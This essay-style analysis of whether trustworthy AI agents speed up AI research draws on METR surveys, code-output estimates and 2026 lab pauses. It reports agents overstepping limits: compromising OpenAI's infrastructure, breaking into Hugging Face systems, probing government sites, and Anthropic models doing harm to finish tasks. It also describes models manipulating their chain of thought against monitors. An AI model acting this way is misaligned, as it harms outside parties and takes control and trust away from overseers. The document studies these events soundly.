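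This forecast is compatible with METR's finding if people keep relaxing their checks as agents improve. They might relax them because they have better evidence about the agents, because other AI systems take over the reviewing, or because they can no longer keep up. Progress could look equally fast in all three cases for a while, but more faults would get through in the last one. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see which case METR expects or whether it looked at human checking separately.

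Records of how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would help settle the question. If they spent a growing share of their day checking while research sped up less and less, checking would probably be limiting the speedup.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

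People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the code changes, which could leave the pace of progress almost unchanged. If every code change once took people the same amount of time, and 12% now take them none while the rest take as long as before, people would get 1 ÷ 0.88, or 1.14, times as much done in the same time. With labour and computing power equally important, algorithmic progress would be only about 7% faster, which would be very hard to see in an index of benchmark scores.

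AI surely also saves people time on many of the changes they still steer. Anthropic's ratings resemble the 88% in this respect, with no category of research work where people were hardly involved. Anthropic's pace rose anyway, so the share of work that involves people can't explain the difference between the companies. The time people spend on each task might explain it, but neither company has published comparable figures. Google DeepMind may also have had less capable agents, or used them less for the research that matters most.

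AI may have helped even where the index held steady, because discoveries tend to get harder over time and a company's progress might otherwise have slowed. It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's faster growth came from its agents, because nobody knows exactly how fast the company would have progressed without them.

In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seems to conflict with the October report, but AI's contribution may have become noticeable only after that report. He may also have meant that AI did much of the work behind the gains, which could be true even if progress was no faster than before. An executive's remark is weaker evidence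 than an index, but it makes the October report less convincing as a counterexample.

### Evidence from code output

Code output offers another way to estimate labour uplift. In its June post, Anthropic wrote that its engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per quarter as they had in previous years. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to work out what this implies for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and their other work matter equally, then

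> labour uplift = √(increase in code output × increase in other work)

If other work has not sped up at all, eight times as much code gives a labour uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa got similar answers across a wide range of assumptions about how well additional code can substitute for other work, such as planning and interpreting results. With the exponent of 0.55 that Redwood Research gives labour, an uplift of 2.8 would make algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast.

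The calculation assumes that each new line of code is as useful as an old one. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though that estimate is rough and comes from much older models. People also use agents to write code that wouldn't have been worth writing by hand. The next table shows how the result changes if new lines count for less.

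| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8.0 times | 2.8 |
| The same function takes 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4 times | 2.1 |
| It takes 1.5 times as many lines, and half of the code has little value | 2.7 times | 1.6 |

Kwa considers an uplift above 2 likely and suggests a central estimate of about 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR give the objections more weight. The share of time that researchers spent coding matters at least as much. If it was 30% instead of 50%, the first figure falls from 2.8 to 1.9, and if it was 70%, it rises to 4.3. Kwa also assumes that people divide their time in the way that is best for research, which may not be true if they enjoy writing code with agents or want to look productive.

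The same data also give some evidence about checking. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her time writing code and half on other work, including checking. If each line still needed as much of that other work, she could at most double her output, even if agents wrote the code instantly. To produce eight times as much in the same hours, she would have to cut the time she spends on other work per line to a quarter or less of what it was.

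Some of that saving must come from planning, meetings and other work that doesn't grow with the number of lines. But unless Anthropic's engineers used to do very little checking, they probably now check each line much less than they did, or have AI check it. That fits the decline in human review comments on open-source AI software. Code output can't show whether the engineers had good evidence for reducing human checking.

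### What researchers report about their own work

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than any of these calculations suggest. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October 2026. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The surveys behind two of Anthropic's model releases had fewer than 20 respondents each, and a later Slack poll had 130. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them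 down.

In its own survey, run from February to April 2026, METR asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful a person's work had become. For example, a researcher who used AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week would report an enormous gain in speed, but the display might hardly matter to her project.

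The 349 respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. They reported a median speedup of 3x from AI. METR also asked in several ways how much AI increased the value of their work, such as how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5x by March 2027.

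Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with the most to say about AI may have been more likely to reply.

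If the ratio of speed to value at Anthropic is the same as in METR's survey, 12 times the speed would mean roughly 6 to 8 times the value. That is within the range Cotra calculated for a doubling of progress, but the agreement is weak support for either number. People who report very large gains may exaggerate more than others, and the staff in the Slack polls may have been particularly enthusiastic.

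METR also asked respondents what permissions they gave AI agents, how they reviewed the agents' work, and whether agents had done harm and tried to hide it. It has not fully analysed the answers, which could show whether people who check less report greater gains in value or only in speed. A difference in speed alone would suggest that people who check less produce more work but not much more value.

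Scientists outside the AI companies report smaller gains. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, this would let them do about 1.2 times as much work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

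This supports the idea that speeding up one stage of research can create a backlog at the next. But testing a hypothesis is different from checking an agent's work. If an AI suggests ten drugs that might slow a disease, a laboratory has to test them even if everyone trusts the AI completely, because the AI can't determine whether they work either. More trustworthy agents would shorten the backlog only where people delay tests to check that the AI has prepared them correctly.

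An AI researcher who trusts an agent's code can start a training run without reading the code, but she still has to wait for the run to finish. Surveys that count both the reading and the waiting as "testing and checking" can't show how much time trust would save.

### The missing figures for safety research

None of these estimates measures the pace of safety research. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's indexes track capabilities. Kwa's calculation uses code from the whole company, and the surveys don't report separate results for people who work on safety. Anthropic's June post cites the agents' success in the weak-to-strong experiment, but a single scored task can't show how fast safety research as a whole is moving.

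METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have shown whether safety's share of computing power grew or shrank as the company's progress sped up, though not what the safety research achieved.

In METR's survey, the organisation's own staff, whose work is largely safety research, reported the lowest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively favours the explanation that its staff answered more carefully because they know about the gap between perceived and actual gains. METR says they may also do different kinds of tasks, or have less opportunity to switch to tasks where AI helps most. If their tasks explain the result, AI may be speeding up safety research less than other work, though METR's staff are a small and unusual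 group.

An index of safety progress would be hard to build. Researchers could track how often models fail a fixed set of tests for deception, for instance, but the rate could drop because newer models recognise the tests. It could also stay the same despite a great deal of progress, if each new model was harder to align than the last.

A survey inside an AI company would be much easier. METR recommends that companies build on its questions about value, and suggests prioritizing answers from managers or productivity researchers over those from individual staff. If a company reported the answers separately for its safety and capabilities teams, and asked each team how much time it spends checking, it could compare the two fields with the same imperfect measure. Exaggeration would matter less if both teams exaggerated about equally.

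## What companies do with labour and compute when trust changes

OpenAI's restrictions on its own models in 2026 help separate the effect of trust from the effect of capability. The company repeatedly stopped or limited work with its strongest models because it no longer considered its safeguards good enough, though the models were as capable as before. Economists call this a natural experiment, because one factor changes while others stay roughly the same, without a designed trial.

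### OpenAI's restrictions in 2026

Most of the restrictions affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The agents had also broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way for models to run code, then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold on August 18.

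On August 7, OpenAI added restrictions on its model Astra because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities under the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Researchers could now run Astra only in more secure environments, with monitoring whenever it used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

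On September 20 a research model gained limited internet access, and on September 25 OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. Monitoring had raised an alert within 15 minutes, and reviewers stepped in about three minutes later. The company still abandoned the training run and planned a new one with more alignment work. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training and internal use resumed on October 1. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

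A smaller case fits the argument about trust more closely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. Existing tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, then used what it had learned to write new tests and improve the model's alignment.

In July and September, OpenAI learned that its agents would overstep their limits and that its containment was weaker than it had thought. In August, OpenAI learned that Astra could do more damage if it overstepped. In the rule for skipping checks, greater misalignment raises *q*, the chance of a fault, and greater hacking ability raises *C*, the loss if the fault gets through. An increase in either gives people reason to restrict an agent.

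Companies may therefore not give an agent more freedom when its alignment improves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes Astra in *An Alien Mind* (2026) as significantly better aligned than the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. He isn't a neutral judge, but if he is right, OpenAI put its strictest rules on the better-aligned model. As models become more capable, alignment may have to improve a good deal just to keep restrictions from tightening.

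### Where the computing power went

OpenAI published figures on how it divided its GPUs, the chips that train and run its models, among reinforcement learning workloads after the August 7 restrictions. In the following week, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline.

These percentages are enough to work out the original split. For a 17.2% rise to replace 85% of a 59.2% fall, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2). If the total before August 7 was 100 units, the allocation changed roughly as follows:

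| | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

OpenAI's researchers lost more than half of their remaining Astra computing power for this work, but their total computing power for it fell by only about 2%. The company interprets this as substitution, and its researchers similarly described finding other uses for GPUs they could no longer use for Astra. Distrust can keep a company from using its best model even when the model is as capable as ever and the chips are available.

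Some of the increase for other models might have happened anyway. RL compute had dropped sharply after July 20, and teams were still moving their work into the more secure environment, so by early August some may have been restarting old experiments. The figures cover only one week at one company, and the 59.2% fall is measured from a level that the July restrictions had already reduced.

A nearly constant GPU total doesn't mean that research continued at nearly the same pace. An experiment on an older model may teach researchers less about how to build the next one. The loss depends on how much an hour of GPU time on other models is worth compared with an hour on Astra:

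| Value of an hour on other models, relative to Astra | Change in the value of the research |
|---|---|
| Equal | −2% |
| Half | −14% |
| A quarter | −27% |

Even these estimates may be too low. They assume that the additional experiments on other models were as useful as the ones already running, but researchers presumably tested their best ideas for those models first. However, some ideas may work just as well on a smaller or older model, and the company would lose little by testing them there.

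The restrictions may also have hurt safety research because some of it has to be done on Astra itself. Researchers can often use another model to test whether a new training method is efficient, but they have to test Astra to find out whether it deceives its users. OpenAI partly made up for this by moving safety and alignment workloads into the secure environments first. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the GPUs in Astra-class RL experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Because the total was much smaller than before, it isn't clear whether these tests got more computing power. Many of them also tested how well the company could contain its models, which is different from making the models more aligned.

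The figures provide little evidence about human checking. OpenAI isolated workloads, blocked network access and expanded automatic monitoring. Its reason for cutting Astra's allocation was not that researchers needed more time to read Astra's work. According to the outline of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, containment is still the company's main safeguard during research, and alignment testing comes before staff use a model. So the August data support the claim that trust affects how much companies use their best models, but not the claim that lighter checking is what speeds up research. The data also cover model training rather than the agents that researchers use daily.

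The September pause would be a better test of delegation, because it also stopped people inside OpenAI from running its latest models with tools. For about six days, researchers who relied on those models had to use older agents or do the work themselves. OpenAI could count the experiments they completed before, during and after the pause, and compare them with the counts for colleagues who had been using older agents all along. If it separated safety teams from the rest, it could also estimate whether safety research or other AI research lost more.

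The two training pauses lasted about 20 days in total. Without them, a company would have 365 days of frontier model training in a year instead of 345, or about 6% more. This is a crude estimate of what better alignment and security together could save. Including the longer hold on the largest RL run and the time engineers spent rebuilding the research environment would raise the estimate, but counting the useful work researchers did during the pauses would lower it.

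### Confidence as the limit on scaling

In his September essay, Pachocki argues that nobody has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling AI responsibly at full speed for much longer. He observes that more computing power has kept producing more intelligent systems that nobody fully understands. As models get smarter, they face situations increasingly unlike their training, and developers can't be sure the values they trained will carry over. There is no satisfactory theory of when they will, and he doubts people can develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

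Without a theory, developers have to test whether their alignment methods worked. Pachocki considers being able to test them arguably more important at present than the methods themselves. OpenAI's main approach has been to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training rewards only the results, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning.

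He reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without written reasoning. There were already doubts about whether written reasoning reflects a model's motives or goals, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research, some of it from Anthropic, in which it did not always do so.

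Pachocki therefore expects confidence in monitoring to become more of a bottleneck for AI progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that he suspected progress on alignment and safety would now set the company's pace. Both forecasts support the link between trust and speed, but the link differs from the one in the researcher's week. Here, progress depends on whether a company has enough evidence to train and run a model at all, and saving an hour of checking on Thursday would not help with that.

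Evidence about a model's alignment has value beyond that of the alignment itself. On Pachocki's account, if OpenAI trained a perfectly aligned model but had no reliable way to tell that it was aligned, it would still have to hold the model back to act responsibly. It might be able to use a slightly less aligned model much sooner if that model's failures were easy to detect.

Pachocki's argument is about what companies can responsibly do, and he doesn't claim that they will stop. In the same essay, he says recursive self-improvement is a focus of OpenAI's research because the company believes it can't stay at the frontier without it. He thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that they are needed to defend against dangerous AI. He wants shared safety standards and international coordination, partly because one company's restraint isn't enough. *An Alien Mind Jakub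 Pachocki Warns Us*, a detailed response to the essay, welcomes its candour but argues that OpenAI still has to turn such statements into commitments, since its default plan is still to move quickly toward self-improving AI.

### Trust without good evidence

Competition could weaken the argument that more trustworthy AI speeds up research. If competition has already led companies to stop checking their AI's work, better alignment will make their research safer but not much faster.

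In the model of checking, a company might do this for two reasons. In the earlier example of severe harm, skipping a one-hour check loses 2 hours on average, so the check is worthwhile. But if nine-tenths of the harm would fall on people outside the company, the company's expected loss is only 12 minutes, and skipping the check is in its interest. Competition can have the same effect by making delay more harmful to the company. If falling an hour behind a rival is as bad for the company as losing three hours of ordinary work, it would skip the check even if it bore all of the harm.

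Several events in 2026 fit this account. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor all training runs in which models had tools. It extended the monitoring only after the incident. According to KSL, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as a temporary halt to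 reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. Its models had reasoned their way to conclusions that suited their task, and they had been willing to do harm to complete it. Anthropic had described both problems in documents published with earlier models, so it knew of them before the incidents but had not treated them as a reason to stop. However, the incidents happened during security tests in which evaluators had removed some safeguards, so they don't show how the models behaved in ordinary research.

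Competition may also affect how companies design their models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says safety experts worry that a more efficient design would make Astra harder to control. Pachocki answered that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring models' reasoning, and that if monitoring became harder, the design would not be the cause. If the experts are right, a company could gain speed by giving up some of the evidence that would justify trusting its models.

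Other events count against the strong version of the claim. OpenAI delayed its most valuable training and accepted lasting monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Heath (2026) called this a substantial compute tax in *Will Anthropic slow down?* and imagined that investors would react strongly if a listed company made such a move. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped when it announced a delay on November 30. One day's share price has many possible causes, but the rise suggests that investors don't always punish caution.

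That delay is the best counterexample. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its model files. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company that ignored evidence about trust would have no reason to do this, though Anthropic had suffered incidents that summer and faced growing criticism from safety researchers.

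These events suggest that companies tend to trust their agents until something visibly goes wrong, and then quickly restrict them. If so, much of the speed that alignment research adds would come from preventing incidents and the pauses that follow, while day-to-day checking might change very little. The gain would also be irregular. A company could see no benefit from better alignment for months, because its researchers had already stopped checking, and then avoid a six-week delay.

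Pressure on companies to trust AI too early could still grow. Condon reported that President Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A company that pauses while others continue loses part of its lead, and it loses more if AI is speeding up research. If AI doubles the pace of research, a rival makes twelve weeks' worth of normal progress during a six-week pause.

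### Who would receive the freed labour

Suppose agents become trustworthy and companies can get far more work out of them. The writer Michael Dickens argues that companies will probably assign AI researchers much as they assign human ones, with a small minority on safety and nearly all the rest on capabilities. Many plans for safe AI depend on using human-level AI to solve alignment, but companies already employ thousands of human researchers. Dickens asks why it wouldn't make sense to have most of them work on alignment now, if it will make sense to have most AI researchers do so later.

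Companies might answer that current AI isn't dangerous enough to justify changing their priorities, and that they will change them when it is. Dickens doubts they will, because the competition that keeps them working on capabilities now will still exist then. The company in second place may be only a few months behind, so the leader can always say that it has to keep going. He would find the promise more convincing if companies were already putting safety first when it conflicted with capabilities work.

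One reply is that safety may not need a larger share. If a company has 100 researchers, 5 of them on safety, and agents multiply everyone's labour tenfold, safety research has the labour of 50 people and capabilities research that of 950. With the labour weights used earlier, 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for capabilities, safety research speeds up 6.3 times and capabilities research 3.2 times, because a shortage of chips holds capabilities research back more. Safety's share of labour could fall from 5% to about 2% before its speedup dropped to that of capabilities research.

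That reply depends on the two weights being different. If both are 0.5, the two fields speed up equally while safety's share stays constant, and safety falls behind as soon as its share shrinks. Equal growth is also enough only if alignment doesn't get harder faster than capabilities research does. Those who make this reply generally accept that it doesn't guarantee success and that more resources would improve safety's chances.

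Another reply is that the ability to automate alignment research is worth having even if companies don't use it at first. A frightening incident might change their priorities, and they could then move a lot of AI labour to safety at once. Agents are much easier to reassign than people, who may need years to learn a new field. But capabilities researchers would have the same agents in the meantime, and the incident might come too late.

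The incidents of 2026 partly tested this idea. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources toward safety after its July incident. 北京商报 reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams. In November, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work from reinforcement learning, initial training and inference, the teams that do most to advance its models. These moves are evidence against the prediction that companies will never change how they allocate staff. However, much of the work was probably security engineering, which protects a company but doesn't teach it how to align its models.

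Moving people to safety research took a decision by senior management, but computing power moved without one. When OpenAI restricted Astra, most of the GPUs this freed went to other models, for whatever experiments were ready to run. The company hasn't said how much of this work was safety research, but since it mostly does capabilities research, most of the experiments ready to run are likely to be capabilities experiments. It expects compute affected by new controls to be put to other uses within its research organisation.

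All of these transfers happened when trust fell, but the argument is about what happens when it rises. Anthropic moved its people because it wanted better alignment and security. If that work succeeds, Anthropic will have less reason to keep them there, and some may go back to making models more capable. Better alignment could therefore reduce safety's share of the labour even as it makes everyone more productive.

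### Safety's share of people and computing power

Safety's share is hard to estimate because the companies' public figures mostly describe transfers or particular costs. A hundred people would be 10% of a technical staff of 1,000 but 2% of a staff of 5,000. The 5% in the example is an assumption that people use in this debate, not a measurement. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divides its computing power, and OpenAI's published records of agent use don't separate safety teams from other teams.

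| Public figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| More than 100 Anthropic technical employees moved to alignment and related work | How many worked on safety before, and how many work on capabilities now |
| About 150 Anthropic product engineers moved to security and reliability | How much of their work is research |
| Monitoring at OpenAI uses about 20% as much compute as the monitored models | How much of the company's compute it monitors, and how much goes to safety research |

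The 20% is a share of the computing power being monitored, not safety's share of OpenAI's total. If the company monitored half of its total computing power, monitoring would add a tenth to the total. That addition would go to watching agents, which doesn't directly produce new knowledge about alignment. More trustworthy agents might reduce this overhead. If a company could safely cut it from 20% to 5%, the same chips could do about 14% more of the monitored work (1.20 ÷ 1.05). Earlier calculations counted only the human time that trust could save, and monitoring takes little human time.

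In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to build an automated alignment researcher, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be provided over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

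OpenAI's pledge to give safety 20% of its computing power covered only what the company had in 2023, so safety's share would have shrunk as the total grew, even if OpenAI had kept the pledge. After tenfold growth, the same amount would have been 2% of the total. The pledge also set no schedule, and outsiders could not check how many chips the safety team was getting.

### Rules that would direct the gain

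A better version of the 2023 pledge would reserve a share of current computing power and have someone outside the company measure it every quarter. If safety's share rose from 5% to 10%, capabilities research would lose about 5% of its chips and, with equal weights for labour and computing power, slow down by less than 3%. The gain for safety research depends on how much it is limited by labour rather than computing power. With a labour weight of 0.8, doubling its chips alone would make it only about 1.15 times as fast. The rule would help much more if safety teams could also use the reserved chips to run agents, since that would increase their labour too.

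Companies could instead give safety teams each new agent before anyone else. Anthropic comes close to this. According to AiSeek's news summary *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), the company says it will wait 14 days after training a model before using it to develop the next generation. If new agents arrived every 90 days and each was 1.5 times as productive as the last, safety researchers who could use each one during those two weeks would get about 8% more labour over the 90 days. This modest gain carries a risk, because the company would be giving some of the work that is hardest to check to the agent it knows least. The two weeks may be more useful for studying the new agent than for delegating research to it.

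A third option is to move safety and alignment workloads first, as OpenAI decided to do in August. This is easy to introduce and works best when secure capacity is scarce, but makes no difference once there is room for every workload. A company could extend the idea by deciding in advance that chips freed by a restriction go to safety research. In August, about 13% of OpenAI's RL compute shifted to other models in a week. Safety teams could use that much at short notice only if they had experiments ready to run.

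A different kind of rule makes capabilities research wait for safety research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually amount to full safety cases. Under a rule like this, finishing the safety work a week sooner would also bring the next model forward by a week. A developer would then have a commercial reason to assign its agents, chips and best people to safety, at least until the run could continue.

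This would work only if the standard of evidence were high and somebody other than the company judged whether the company had met it. Otherwise competition would encourage the company to accept a weak safety case, and it could use its agents to write that case faster without learning anything about the model. Pachocki suggests that independent auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce shared standards. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by companies and for government measures that change companies' incentives and make their activities easier to monitor.

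The rules also differ in how easily a company could get around them. If computing power were reserved for safety research, a company could relabel projects, since work that stops agents from cheating could plausibly count as either safety or capabilities research. Pachocki says that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. A requirement to show that a model is safe before training continues depends less on such labels, because it applies to the model itself. But it would support only the safety research that helps the next model pass. Work on problems that might appear three models later would still need its own reserved share of computing power.
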